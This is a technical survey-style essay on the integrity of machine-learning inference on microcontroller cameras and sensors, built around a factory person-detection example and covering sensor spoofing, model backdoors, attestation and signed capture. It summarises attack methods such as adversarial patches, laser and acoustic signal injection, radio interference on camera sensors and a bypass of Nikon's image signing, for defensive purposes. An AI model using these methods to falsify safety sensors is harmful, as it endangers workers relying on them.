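# Integrity of machine-learning inference on embedded and IoT devices

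## The inference pipeline and what must be authentic

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers fitted to examples during training. Inference means running the trained model on new data, such as taking a picture and producing the label "person". Much inference takes place on servers, but cameras, wearables and industrial sensors increasingly do it themselves. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) gives the usual reasons: the device has to react at once, keep private data local, save the energy that communication uses, or work without a steady connection.

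Many of these devices contain a microcontroller (MCU), a low-cost single-chip computer that typically has tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. MCUs lack virtual memory, which laptops and phones use to keep programs out of each other's data, so hostile code on the chip can often read and overwrite everything else. Other machines act on what these devices report, so an attacker who can alter a report can influence what those machines do.

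A microcontroller with a camera might watch the floor around an industrial machine and, for each picture, send "person" or "no person" to the controller that starts and stops the machine. A false "no person" lets the machine run while somebody stands next to it. A false "person" only halts production, but anyone who can cause one at will can keep production halted.

### From light to message

The pipeline begins with an image sensor, a chip that turns light into numbers. Software called a driver configures the sensor, and a direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that copies data without occupying the processor, moves the pixels into a buffer in memory. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), a study of attacks on microcontroller models, used a second microcontroller to imitate the sensor's interface, fed substitute samples into commercial boards and read the predicted label from their output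 pins. An ordinary sensor interface does not identify the chip connected to it. An attacker with physical access to the machine could therefore unplug the camera's sensor and keep supplying a picture of an empty floor. Malware can do the same without physical access by overwriting the buffer, or by stopping the transfer so that an old picture stays in place.

Preprocessing code then crops and shrinks the picture and rescales its values. The person-detection model in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard test suite for such devices, takes a picture of 96 × 96 pixels, which at one byte per value is 9 KB in greyscale or 27 KB in colour. Attackers can exploit this step without knowing anything about the model, as Sang and colleagues did in 2023. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews their attack, which inserted code that changed image parameters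 during preprocessing and compromised 81.56% of 320 Android apps. On a microcontroller, the same attack would require changing the firmware, the software stored on the chip. For the camera, cropping out the side of the picture where people walk in would be enough.

The interpreter comes next. It is commonly TensorFlow Lite Micro, a software library that reads the model's structure and weights and runs its layers in order. The benchmark's model occupies 325 KB. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) tests a protection scheme for inference on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a typical development board with 256 KB of working memory in total. On such a board, the benchmark's weights have to stay in flash, the chip's permanent storage, while working memory holds the picture, the intermediate results and the interpreter's scratch space. Anyone who can write to flash can replace the model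 or add to it. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack by Li and colleagues, inserts a branch into a finished model that changes the output only when a chosen trigger appears in the picture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. A camera with such a branch could pass its acceptance tests and still send "no person" whenever a certain sticker was in view. An attacker can also make cruder changes, such as flipping a few bits in the weights or patching the interpreter so that it skips the model and returns a constant.

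The model outputs a pair of scores that sum to one, such as 0.91 for "person" and 0.09 for "no person". Darvishi warns that such scores "are not calibrated facts", and that the application needs a rule for turning them into a decision, such as setting a threshold or requiring several pictures in a row to agree. This rule is a good target for attackers, because if they raise the threshold for "person" from 0.5 to 0.999, the camera will hardly ever report anyone, even though the sensor, picture and weights are untouched. Darvishi recommends that developers document, test and version these rules together with the model, which makes as much sense for security as for quality.

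Finally, the device sends its message or, in simpler designs, sets the voltage on a pin that drives a relay. An attacker can change the message on its way to the controller, or record a genuine "no person" message at night and replay it during the day shift. An attacker can also block the message, but that is the easiest failure to handle because the controller can treat silence as "person".

### Three properties, none of them accuracy

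These manipulations threaten three properties. Input authenticity means that the data the model receives is what the intended sensor measured at the intended time, unaltered. Process integrity means that the intended program ran the intended model from start to finish without interference. Output authenticity means that the reported result is the one this execution produced and not a replay. Kiri and colleagues set nearly the same conditions for accepting a result from a device: the device must capture the inputs correctly from the physical interface, execute the code correctly on the intended model, and report a result that corresponds exactly to that execution.

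Each property can fail while the others hold. If a counterfeit sensor is wired to the device, the right program can run the right model and report its result accurately, but the input pictures show a floor that does not exist. If an attacker adds a trigger to the model, the pictures it processes are still genuine. If an attacker replays a message, the original inference was still sound.

An authentic "no person" result can still be false. The model in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* reaches about 86% accuracy on its test pictures, so roughly one answer in seven is wrong with no attacker present, and the benchmark accepts entries down to 80%. The training pictures of people show at least one person who fills more than 2.5% of the image, about 230 of the 9,216 pixels, which gives little assurance that the model will detect a worker at the far end of the hall. *Wake Vision* (2024) describes a dataset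 of almost six million images for the same task. It improved test accuracy by up to 6.6% over its predecessor, which the paper describes as unfit for production because of its label errors and small size. Better data reduce errors but do not eliminate them, and cryptography cannot correct them. A forged "no person" can also be true if the floor happens to be empty, but the controller still has no good reason to accept it.

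The line between the two is less obvious when someone deceives the sensor or the model from outside. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Suppose a worker wears a jacket printed with a pattern designed to do this. The sensor, the model and the device's reporting all work correctly, but the result is wrong. A photograph of an empty floor taped over the lens also satisfies the definition of input authenticity, since the sensor did measure the photograph. If the attacker instead injects the jacket's pattern through the sensor wiring, input authenticity fails, and a mechanism that protects the wiring would stop the attack.

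### What changes when inference leaves the server

On a server, the model's provider owns the machine, chooses the software and controls physical access. Kiri and colleagues note that verifying inference is therefore usually not a major concern there. If the plant's camera sent its pictures to such a server, an attacker could still tamper with the camera, so ensuring authentic inputs is a problem in both arrangements. Local inference adds problems in the steps after the input. A server that holds the picture can store it, run the model again, or compare it with what another camera saw. The controller receives only one word and cannot tell a forged word from a genuine one.

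The device that produces this word also has weaker protection than a server. Limits on cost, size and power leave little room for security mechanisms, and Kiri and colleagues point to a surge in malware aimed at such devices in recent years. Tsiatsikas and colleagues stress that local inference keeps the data on the device and reduces its exposure to attacks over the network. These observations are compatible, because local inference sends fewer pictures over the network but runs on a device that an attacker can physically reach.

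### Who might falsify a result

Most research addresses attacks by remote malware. The malware arrives over the network, through a bug in the communication code or a stolen update credential, and then controls the ordinary software on the chip. In the model that Kiri and colleagues use, it can read and change all unprotected code and data and can intercept, alter and replay messages. It cannot tamper with the hardware, but it can attack every camera of the same type at once.

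Someone with physical access can attack only one device at a time but has more ways to do it: reading out the flash, tapping the wires, or disturbing the power supply so that the processor skips an instruction. A claim of protection against this attacker may cover only some of these attacks. Kiri and colleagues, for example, consider an attacker who copies the flash but exclude fault injection, invasive changes to the hardware, and side channels (leaks through timing or power consumption).

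In a case from September 2026, hackers took down a camera above a road and copied nearly all its data. The camera was operated by Flock Safety, an American company whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles to record their number plates in a searchable database. The hackers gave the files to the news sites 404 Media and WIRED, which investigated together (Cox, 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*). The camera ran Android, and several parts of its storage were unencrypted. One of these held a key that unlocked another part containing much of the recorded video and many still images, though much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted (Constantin, 2026, *Why just destroy them*). TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) puts the footage at 27,321 clips of a second or two each.

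In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Flock camera. According to Constantin, Flock responded that the flaws required physical access and that images stayed on a device only briefly after upload. The hackers had physical access, and the recovered footage seems to contradict Flock's claim about how long images stayed on the device. After the 2026 reports, Flock said that removing its cameras was illegal, that it had received no report through its disclosure process and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims.

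This was a loss of confidentiality. None of the accounts describes a forged reading, and the camera is closer to a phone than to a microcontroller. Flock's servers apparently read the number plates, as TechSpot notes, but the camera selected and cropped the pictures to upload, so altered software on it could have controlled what the servers received. Where the key was stored matters for integrity because, if it had been a key for authenticating reports, anyone who copied it could have produced reports in that camera's name from anywhere.

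A supplier can do harm before the device reaches the plant by delivering firmware with a hidden function or a model with a trigger trained into it. Comparing the model with a reference copy does not reveal the trigger if the copy contains it too. Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's provider is honest, reasoning that a provider who can choose the model anyway gains nothing by forging its results. That is reasonable where the provider and user want the same thing, but a plant that buys cameras from a chain of vendors has to establish that each vendor shares its interests.

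The device's owner is a difficult attacker to defend against. Each "person" result reduces the plant's output, so a shift manager under pressure may prefer a camera that detects fewer people. The owner has the administrator's password, unlimited time with the hardware and good reasons to open the housing. To guard against the owner, the device has to convince someone else, such as an insurer, an inspector or the machine's manufacturer, with evidence that the owner cannot produce alone.

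### The tools: hashes, keys and a protected corner of the chip

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a 325 KB model. Changing a single bit of the model gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second model with the same fingerprint. A verifier that knows the correct fingerprint can therefore check a model without holding a copy. But the fingerprint is not secret, so malware that has replaced the model can send the old value.

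A secret key closes that gap. With a message authentication code (MAC), the camera and the controller share a key *k*, and the camera attaches to each message a short tag computed from *k* and the message. An attacker without *k* cannot produce a valid tag for an altered or invented message. But because both sides hold the key, an inspector who sees a tag later cannot tell which of them produced it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures therefore suit the case of the untrusted owner, but they require much more computation.

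Neither technique stops a replay, because last night's tag on "no person" is still correct today. So the controller first sends a nonce, a value *N* that it uses only once, and the camera answers with "no person" and the tag

MAC(*k*, "no person" ‖ *N*),

where ‖ joins the two pieces of data. An old answer contains an old *N*, and the controller rejects it. A counter that only ever rises can do the same job, and Kiri and colleagues use one. The nonce shows that the device made the answer after the question. It does not show that the picture is equally recent, and an answer based on a ten-minute-old frame would pass.

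This protection depends on who can use the key. If *k* is in ordinary memory, malware can read it and authenticate any data. Designers therefore give the key to a root of trust, the small set of hardware and software that everyone has to assume is trustworthy. They place the root of trust in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the device's software. Arm's version for microcontrollers, TrustZone-M, divides the chip into a Secure World and a Normal World. When the device starts, Secure World code marks each memory region and peripheral as secure or non-secure. The hardware then blocks Normal World code from accessing secure regions and lets it call into the Secure World only at designated entry points. DMA controllers need the same restriction because they copy memory without the processor and could otherwise move data between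 the two worlds. Secure World code can also change which regions and peripherals are secure while the device runs.

Limited memory and the need for a small trusted computing base (TCB) make it hard to put the whole inference into the Secure World. The board that Kiri and colleagues used reserves 64 KB of its working memory for the Secure World. Their 76 KB model did not fit, even though it is far smaller than the benchmark's. The TCB is all the code and hardware that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. A driver and an inference library add tens of thousands of lines of code to it, and a bug in any of them could expose the keys kept in the Secure World.

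Designers therefore usually keep the Secure World small and use it to produce evidence of what happens outside it. In remote attestation, the device proves to a verifier which software it holds. A proof of execution also shows that a specific function ran to completion on the device and produced the given output.

### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues provide the broadest view of how far research has addressed these threats. They reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on the security of on-device inference from 2019 to 2025, apparently made up of ten earlier surveys and 61 technical papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences.

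| What the attack targets | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision, through adversarial examples | 6 | 0 |
| The model as intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| The hardware, mostly through side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Private data | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity of the model or the pipeline | 2 | 3 |
| Availability | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, one short of the review's total, but the missing paper would not change the pattern. About six in ten defences protect the model against theft, and about one in fifteen protects its integrity. None addresses adversarial examples or attacks on availability. Only two defence papers deal with microcontroller-class models, and both date from 2025 and concern integrity.

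Some of the imbalance comes from the search. Besides the general word "defence", the query for defence papers contained "obfuscation", "model protection", "privacy-preserving" and "differential privacy", which all favour work on secrecy. It did not contain "attestation", "integrity" or "robustness". The zero for adversarial examples also applies only to this collection. The review cites an earlier survey, by Huckelberry and colleagues, that considers adversarial training (training the model on such examples) a workable defence on microcontrollers.

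Still, the emphasis on secrecy probably reflects who has had a reason to pay for protection. Model providers regard their models as valuable property, while a forged "no person" result harms somebody else. Protecting a model from theft does not ensure the integrity of its results. Kiri and colleagues compared their design with four earlier systems that use TrustZone to shield a model on a device. By their assessment, which naturally favours their own work, all four keep the protected part of the model secret, but none lets a verifier detect a forged result.

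## Authentic inputs: from the physical signal to memory

An attacker can tamper with an image in the scene in front of the lens, in the sensor and its wiring, or on the digital path through driver and memory. Cryptography can help only once the image is digital. Attacks on the scene or the sensor's electronics happen earlier and need other defences.

### Adversarial objects in the scene

An attacker who can change the scene doesn't need to tamper with the device. For example, a person could approach the machine behind a board painted like the floor. An adversarial object, such as a sticker, a patch or the printed jacket mentioned earlier, is a subtler way to avoid detection. To design one, an attacker takes a copy of the model or a similar model, starts with a random pattern and changes it step by step to lower the score for "person". Repeating this over many pictures, with different distances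 and lighting, produces a pattern that has a chance of working when printed on cloth.

The camera records such a scene accurately, so a protected driver or a signature would not stop the pattern from reaching the model. The remedy has to be a model trained to resist such patterns, a second sensor that does not depend on appearance, or a rule about what people may bring near the machine. A stored copy of the picture would help afterwards, because an inspector would see a person in an unusual jacket.

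An attacker who uses adversarial objects has to place something in the camera's view. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that radio interference with the sensor avoids this, since it needs neither access to the object nor a line of sight, and that it can disrupt several cameras at once.

### How sound and light become false readings

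A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, but other physical effects can produce the same voltage, and the electronics that follow cannot distinguish the causes. Signal injection attacks exploit this. Earlier researchers had used sound to disable gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues went further in *WALNUT* (2017), making accelerometers, the motion sensors in phones and fitness trackers, report values the attacker chose.

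The accelerometers they studied contain a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts by a distance *d*, and the chip reports the acceleration −*k*ₛ*d*/*m*, where *k*ₛ is the stiffness of the springs and *m* the mass. Sound waves push the mass too. The reading is then the true acceleration *s*(*t*) plus a false part:

ŝ(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *A*₁*A*₀ cos(2π*Ft* + φ)

Here *A*₀ is the amplitude of the tone, *F* its frequency and φ its phase. *A*₁ describes how strongly the tone moves the mass. It reaches its maximum of 1 at the natural frequency of the mass and springs, which was 2.9 kHz in the model Trippel and colleagues used to test the equation.

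In an accelerometer, a low-pass filter is supposed to remove fast signals before the analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) samples the voltage. In many accelerometers the filter lets through some of a high-frequency tone, which the ADC then samples too slowly to follow. The samples show a slower wave with frequency |*F* − *N* × *f*ₛ|, where *F* is the tone's frequency, *f*ₛ is the sampling rate and *N* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 1,000 samples a second, a 2,900 Hz tone looks like a 100 Hz vibration. The ADC samples a 3,000 Hz tone at the same point of its wave each time, so the tone looks like a constant acceleration.

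The amplifier ahead of the filter can also be a weakness. A loud tone drives the amplifier beyond its range, so it cuts off the peaks on one side of the wave more than on the other. The average of the wave is then no longer zero, and even a good filter passes that average on as steady motion. Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 75% were open to fluctuating false readings through the filter and 65% to constant ones through the amplifier. Trippel and colleagues used a five-dollar speaker to add 3,000 steps an hour to a Fitbit, and a music file on a phone to steer a toy car controlled by the phone's accelerometer.

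This kind of control is hard to maintain. If the sampling clock in the example runs just 0.01% fast, the constant reading turns into a wave that repeats about every three seconds. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that earlier approaches had ignored such drift and that few attacks had effectively controlled sensors inside real products. The paper looked for injection methods that would control them effectively.

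Microphones can respond to light as if it were sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's current with a recorded voice command, so that the beam's brightness followed the sound wave, and aimed the beam at a microphone's opening. Five milliwatts, the power of a laser pointer, were enough to control many smart-home devices, and about 60 milliwatts controlled phones and tablets. The attack worked through closed windows and at 110 metres, the longest distance the team could safely use. Earlier attacks with inaudible sound had reached less than eight metres. However, the laser needs a line of sight to the microphone.

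LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. According to Sugawara and colleagues, Shin and colleagues and later Cao and colleagues used precisely controlled light signals to make a LiDAR detect an object where there was none. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and each pulse has to go out and back, so a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real one makes an object appear 15 metres closer. It makes more sense to count such a reading as false than as accurate, because a LiDAR's output is a distance and nothing is there at that distance, even though the light did reach the receiver, as it does with a printed jacket.

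Signing the reading later cannot expose any of these attacks. If the true value is *x* and the attacker's signal adds δ, the ADC produces *x* + δ. The device then computes the tag MAC(*k*, *x* + δ ‖ *N*) with its secret key *k* and the nonce *N*. The verifier computes the same tag from the same number and accepts the reading. No digital copy of *x* alone ever existed, so the verifier has nothing to compare the reading with.

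### Radio interference on cameras

Cables and circuit-board tracks act as unintended antennas. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used this to produce glitches of chosen width and position in the pictures of eight commercial camera systems. Two studies from 2025 show that an attacker can go much further, and that the results depend heavily on the type of image sensor.

*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang et al., 2025) attacks CCD cameras, which remain common in professional and scientific use. A CCD sensor sends its pixels one after another, as analogue voltages, along a fairly long path to the ADC. An attacker who varies the strength of a radio signal in step with this sequence can control which pixel each part of the signal affects, and so draw a picture. The main test camera takes 50 pictures a second, each with 582 rows of 976 pixels. By the paper's formula, each row takes 1/(50 × 582)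 seconds, about 34 microseconds, and the transmitter has to deliver about 28 million brightness values a second. The carrier frequency must also match a multiple of half the camera's sampling rate, or stripes cover the picture, for the same reason that a mistuned tone makes an accelerometer reading waver. The attacker detects the start of each picture from the camera's radio leakage.

The attack worked on all 15 commercial cameras that the team tested, in their original metal cases. When Ren and colleagues injected figures of people into 60 night scenes, three object detectors found the figures every time. The attack also hid real fires. On two sets of pictures, it reduced the share of fires that two fire detectors found from between 58% and 68% to between 4% and 11%. On the plant's camera, injected figures would halt the machine, while the hidden fires correspond to the dangerous false "no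 person". The antenna was seven centimetres from the camera in these trials.

Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in cameras with CMOS sensors, the cheaper type that most devices now use. Interference with CMOS sensors is cruder, though still harmful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, connected a common five-megapixel CMOS sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They placed an antenna five centimetres from the cable and drove it with a three-watt amplifier. At a carrier frequency of 84.68 MHz, semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue appeared across the picture.

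The team photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen, with and without the interference, and ran six object detectors on the photographs. Four small detectors from the YOLO family found between 71% and 77% of the labelled objects without interference and between 51% and 61% with it. The other two detectors, which are larger, lost much less, falling from 74.2% to 73.5% and from 74.5% to 70.2%. The labels covered people, vehicles and traffic lights together, so the figures do not show how many people the detectors missed. Microcontroller models are smaller than any of the six, so the plant's camera would do worse if size explains the difference. But the detectors also differ in design, and six are too few to establish whether size is the cause.

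These attacks weaken quickly with distance. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a three-watt signal no longer had a visible effect at 20 centimetres. If the required power grows with the square of the distance, as is usually assumed, matching the effect of three watts at five centimetres would take 1,200 watts at one metre and 120,000 watts at ten metres. This rule is only approximate at such close range, and a directional antenna would considerably reduce the power needed. Even so, the more likely attacker is someone who can hide a small transmitter beside the camera. In the plant, that could be the shift manager who wants fewer stops.

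### Catching interference with covered pixels

Many image sensors contain pixels under an opaque cover, which manufacturers use to find the sensor's level for black. No light reaches them, so their values should be stable whatever the scene, but radio interference disturbs them along with the others. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an alarm. They choose a threshold θ that noise alone rarely exceeds and flag the picture if a covered pixel does exceed it. Suppose the attack raises these values by δ, and *N*(*x*) is the probability that the noise is at most *x*. An attack that alters *r* rows then escapes notice with probability

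*N*(θ − δ)ʳ,

which shrinks quickly as *r* grows, provided the noise in different rows is roughly independent.

Most manufacturers do not give users access to the covered pixels, so the team taped over part of the sensor and used the raw values from that area. Interference raised the average standard deviation of these values from 1.5 to 40.4. With a threshold on the standard deviation, the alarm missed 2.7% of attacked pictures and falsely flagged 2.7% of normal ones on the default sensor. On three other sensors, this error rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi. A neural network trained for the same job was nearly perfect but needed 100 to 200 milliseconds.

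Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to evade the alarm in 30 pictures to control one second of video, with a probability of 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This figure is correct only if misses are independent from one picture to the next. An attacker who finds a frequency and power that evade the alarm once can keep using them, so misses probably come in runs. At 30 pictures a second, a 2.7% false-alarm rate also produces nearly one false alarm a second, so the alarm needs a rule, such as a majority vote over several pictures, before it may stop a machine.

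Whether a signature could help also depends on where the interference enters. If it corrupts digital data on the cable, a tag computed inside the sensor would no longer match, and the receiver would notice. But the coloured bands probably arise in the sensor's analogue electronics, before any circuit could compute a tag, so a signature would not detect them. The covered pixels can expose both types of interference, but not malware that replaces the whole picture, including those pixels.

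### Malware between the sensor and the model

Malware can overwrite or freeze the picture buffer, but changing the sensor's settings is harder to notice. A driver configures an image sensor by writing to its registers, small memory cells that hold the exposure time, the amplification and the part of the image to read out. Malware with access to the same registers can shorten the exposure until the floor is almost black, or move the read-out window away from the side where people walk in. Many sensors also have a test mode that malware could turn on to output a fixed pattern. A check that compares the buffer with the sensor's output would miss these changes, because they affect the output itself.

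Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, therefore treat settings as part of what a sensing function depends on. They define the context of a function *F*, written Ctx(*F*), as every memory address that *F* reads or writes, including the data and configuration registers of the chip's peripherals, the circuits that handle input and output. They then require

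Ctx(*F*) ∩ Ctx(*F*_Adv) = ∅,

where *F*_Adv is all untrusted code and ∩ stands for interference: untrusted code must not modify any address that *F* uses while *F* runs. The condition permits changes in the physical world. If the room gets warmer, a thermometer function should report it.

The direct way to enforce this on a chip with TrustZone-M is to reserve the camera's peripherals for the Secure World. According to Joia Neto and colleagues, some peripherals always remain open to both worlds, others can be assigned to one of them, and a few can also react to the security state themselves. The designer has to check which peripherals the particular chip can reserve, including the interface for the sensor's settings. If the pictures arrive through a reserved interface but the settings go out through an open one, malware cannot alter the pictures directly but can still darken them by changing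 the settings.

Reserving the peripherals also moves their driver into the Secure World, which enlarges the trusted computing base. *Secure and Safe Edge Computing for the Internet-of-Things* (Liu, 2020) describes several systems that accept a larger base. In PROTC, which protects a drone's peripherals, applications send encrypted requests and a small trusted component decides whether to carry them out. SecDeep places the sensor drivers in a TEE together with the deep-learning code that handles confidential data. For microcontrollers without a TEE, Liu proposes Aerogel, which checks each access to a sensor and runs applications in WebAssembly, a format originally meant for running untrusted code safely in web browsers. The checks added between 0.14% and 1.04% to the running time of the test applications. Aerogel relies on software alone, so malware that reaches the firmware outside the WebAssembly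 environment would bypass it.

### Reading the sensor inside the proven function

A proof of execution can keep the driver out of the Secure World. Kiri and colleagues put the driver and the inference code into one function, which reads the sensor and immediately runs the model on the result. The proof covers the code of the whole function, so a verifier who accepts it also knows which instructions fetched the picture, without seeing the picture. Other software cannot swap the data between reading and inference.

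This works only if the function is written with an attacker in mind. Kiri and colleagues make the model's provider responsible for reading from properly configured peripherals. The function should write every relevant setting itself at the start, because an external sensor keeps any settings that malware wrote before the function ran. If malware changed a camera's exposure so that the picture is black, a function that assumes the usual exposure would still run as intended and produce a valid proof.

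VERSA, a 2022 design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, has the stated aim of "privacy from birth" for sensed data. Kiri and colleagues list it among mechanisms that protect the confidentiality of sensor input. Confidentiality would matter in the plant too, since workers may object to malware watching them. But keeping a picture secret does not show that it is genuine, and a controller that relies on the answer also needs evidence of where the data came from.

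Joia Neto and colleagues state that a proof of execution can protect data from the moment it is first digitised. A microcontroller that reads an analogue thermometer through its own ADC digitises the signal inside the protected chip. Most cameras, however, digitise the image in the sensor and send the data over a cable, so digitisation happens outside the chip that issues the proof.

In the camera demonstration by Kiri and colleagues, the board receives pictures over a UART, a simple serial link that sends one bit at a time and cannot identify the sender. An inference took 1,428 milliseconds with the camera attached, against 1,162 when the function read a stored picture from flash. The difference of about 267 milliseconds is the time needed to send a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture at 115,200 bits a second, a common speed for such links. The 96 × 96 greyscale picture from the plant would take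 0.8 seconds at that speed.

The proof in this set-up shows that the intended function read certain bytes from the serial port and classified them, but not that a camera sent them. The guarantee begins at the pin where the bytes enter the chip, so it does not cover the camera module, its firmware or the cable. An attacker who connected a counterfeit sensor would therefore obtain valid proofs of "no person", and swapping a plug-in camera may not require opening the chip's housing.

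### Sensors that sign their own pictures

To move the start of the guarantee across the cable, the sensor needs a key of its own. The microcontroller sends it a nonce *N*. The sensor takes a picture *P* with the settings *S*, and returns both with the tag

MAC(*k*, *P* ‖ *S* ‖ *N*).

The protected function on the microcontroller checks the tag before running the model, so it can detect a substituted picture, a changed exposure time or a replayed older recording. For a greyscale picture of 9,216 bytes, a 32-byte tag adds about 0.35% to the data on the cable. The added sensor hardware is a greater burden than the extra data, because the sensor needs circuits to compute the tag and secure storage for the key.

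A sensor like this still signs whatever its analogue electronics produce, including the false values described above. Its readings can also be trusted only if nobody has tampered with the sensor itself. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines malicious circuits that a supplier or manufacturer could build into a sensor. The sensor behaves normally until it receives a particular physical trigger that an unmodified sensor would not respond to. Because the altered sensor holds the genuine key, its false readings would carry valid tags.

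Camera makers have tried signing pictures on a larger scale. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images, so that a newspaper, for instance, can check that a picture came from a camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware that added such a service to its Z6III camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it, which he reported in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

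The camera has a multiple-exposure mode that blends several pictures into one. The first picture can be an existing file on the memory card, and the camera signed the blend without establishing where that file came from. Horshack began with a picture from a camera that had no signing function. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later took an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and had the camera sign an exact copy of it. He did not need to steal the key or break the cryptography, because the signing function accepted data from a source other than the sensor.

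Nikon suspended the service in early September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued, which link each camera's key to the manufacturer. PetaPixel reported that this did not end the problem, because cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The available verification tools also checked for revoked certificates only if the user enabled that check. When Horshack enabled it, his forgeries failed.

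Other manufacturers have continued with signed capture. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that adds trusted timestamps to pictures from two of its cameras. A timestamp helps establish when a picture was signed, but it cannot rule out that the camera was pointing at a screen.

The Nikon case implies two requirements for the plant. The circuit that computes the tag must take its pixels straight from the sensor, with no way for stored files or test images to reach it. The machine's controller, or whoever checks signatures for it, must also receive notice when the manufacturer revokes a key and refuse pictures or results that depend on that key. The second requirement is difficult to meet in a factory that deliberately keeps its machines off the internet.

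### Plausibility checks and second sensors

Some false readings are implausible enough to detect. *GhostTac* (2026) reports radio interference with 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers, five of them from robot hands. In one case the false reading was larger than any normal touch could produce, so a simple range limit would have caught it. However, an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, and a physical plausibility check can't rule out a person injected into a CCD image, because such a scene is physically possible.

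Simple checks can still rule out the crudest forgeries. Two pictures from a real sensor are almost never identical to the last bit, because the noise differs, so an exact repeat suggests a frozen buffer. The controller can also switch a small lamp in the camera's view on and off in a random pattern and check that the pattern appears in the pictures. An old recording will fail this test. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier defences that likewise embed a secret pattern in a sensor's signal and check that it returns. The lamp does not protect against someone who alters only the part of the picture where the worker stands.

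A second camera appears to offer more protection. The benchmark model's 86% accuracy would be consistent with a camera that misses 14% of the people in front of it and raises a false alarm for 14% of empty scenes. If two such cameras make independent errors and the machine stops whenever either reports a person, the share of people missed falls to 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%, but false alarms rise to 26%. If the machine stops only when both cameras report a person, it would miss 26% of people and raise false alarms for about 2% of empty scenes, and an attacker would need to deceive only one camera to keep it running.

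The calculation holds for accidents, but an attacker looks for weaknesses that both cameras share, and two cameras of the same type share many. They run the same firmware, so one software flaw exposes both to attack. They use the same model, so the same jacket may fool it from either angle. If their cables run side by side, one transmitter may disturb both at the same frequency. Comparing the two pictures directly helps little against such interference. Zhang and colleagues note that making two image sensors with millions of pixels behave identically is impractical, and that small differences between them would cause both false alarms and missed attacks.

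Combining sensors that work on different principles is a better choice, but it is no guarantee either. Sugawara and colleagues cite work by Nashimoto and colleagues, who used sound to attack algorithms that merge readings from accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers. An attacker may not need to control all of these sensors if the algorithm gives enough weight to the ones that respond to sound.

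In the plant, a pressure mat in front of the machine would complement the camera well. A printed jacket that fools the camera would not change the weight on the mat, and an interference signal tuned to the camera's cable is unlikely to affect the mat in the way the attacker wants. But if the mat reported to the camera's microcontroller, a single attacker could still defeat both sensors by using malware there to discard the mat's signal and the picture. The mat therefore needs its own connection to the machine's controller, which has to compare the mat's signal with the camera's result.

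## Checking that the right program and model are installed

A genuine picture can still produce a false answer if the wrong model processes it. An attacker could replace the camera's model with one of the same size that accepts the same 96 × 96 picture and returns the same kind of score pair, but always scores "no person" higher. The messages to the controller would look the same.

Vakulenko (2020) explains in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* that developers who use TensorFlow Lite Micro build the model into the firmware as a block of data, while more capable devices can keep it as a separate file. Malware that can write to the storage can replace the model, and so can anyone who connects to an open debug port, the interface through which developers read and change a chip's memory.

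### Secure boot and signed models

Secure boot keeps altered software from starting. The chip first runs a short program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks a public key against a hash of that key stored in fuses, which are memory cells that a manufacturer can set once and never reset. It then uses the key to check the signature on the next program, and starts that program only if the signature is valid. Each program checks the next one in the same way, until the camera's own application runs.

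The firmware's signature also covers any model inside the firmware. If the model comes from another company or has its own update schedule, the device needs a separate key for verifying models, as Vakulenko notes. The firmware and model can both have valid signatures and still be incompatible. A new model might expect pixel values between −1 and 1 where the old firmware supplies 0 to 255, or it might need a different threshold for "person". The supplier can prevent this by also signing a list of hashes for the firmware, model and decision rule that it tested together.

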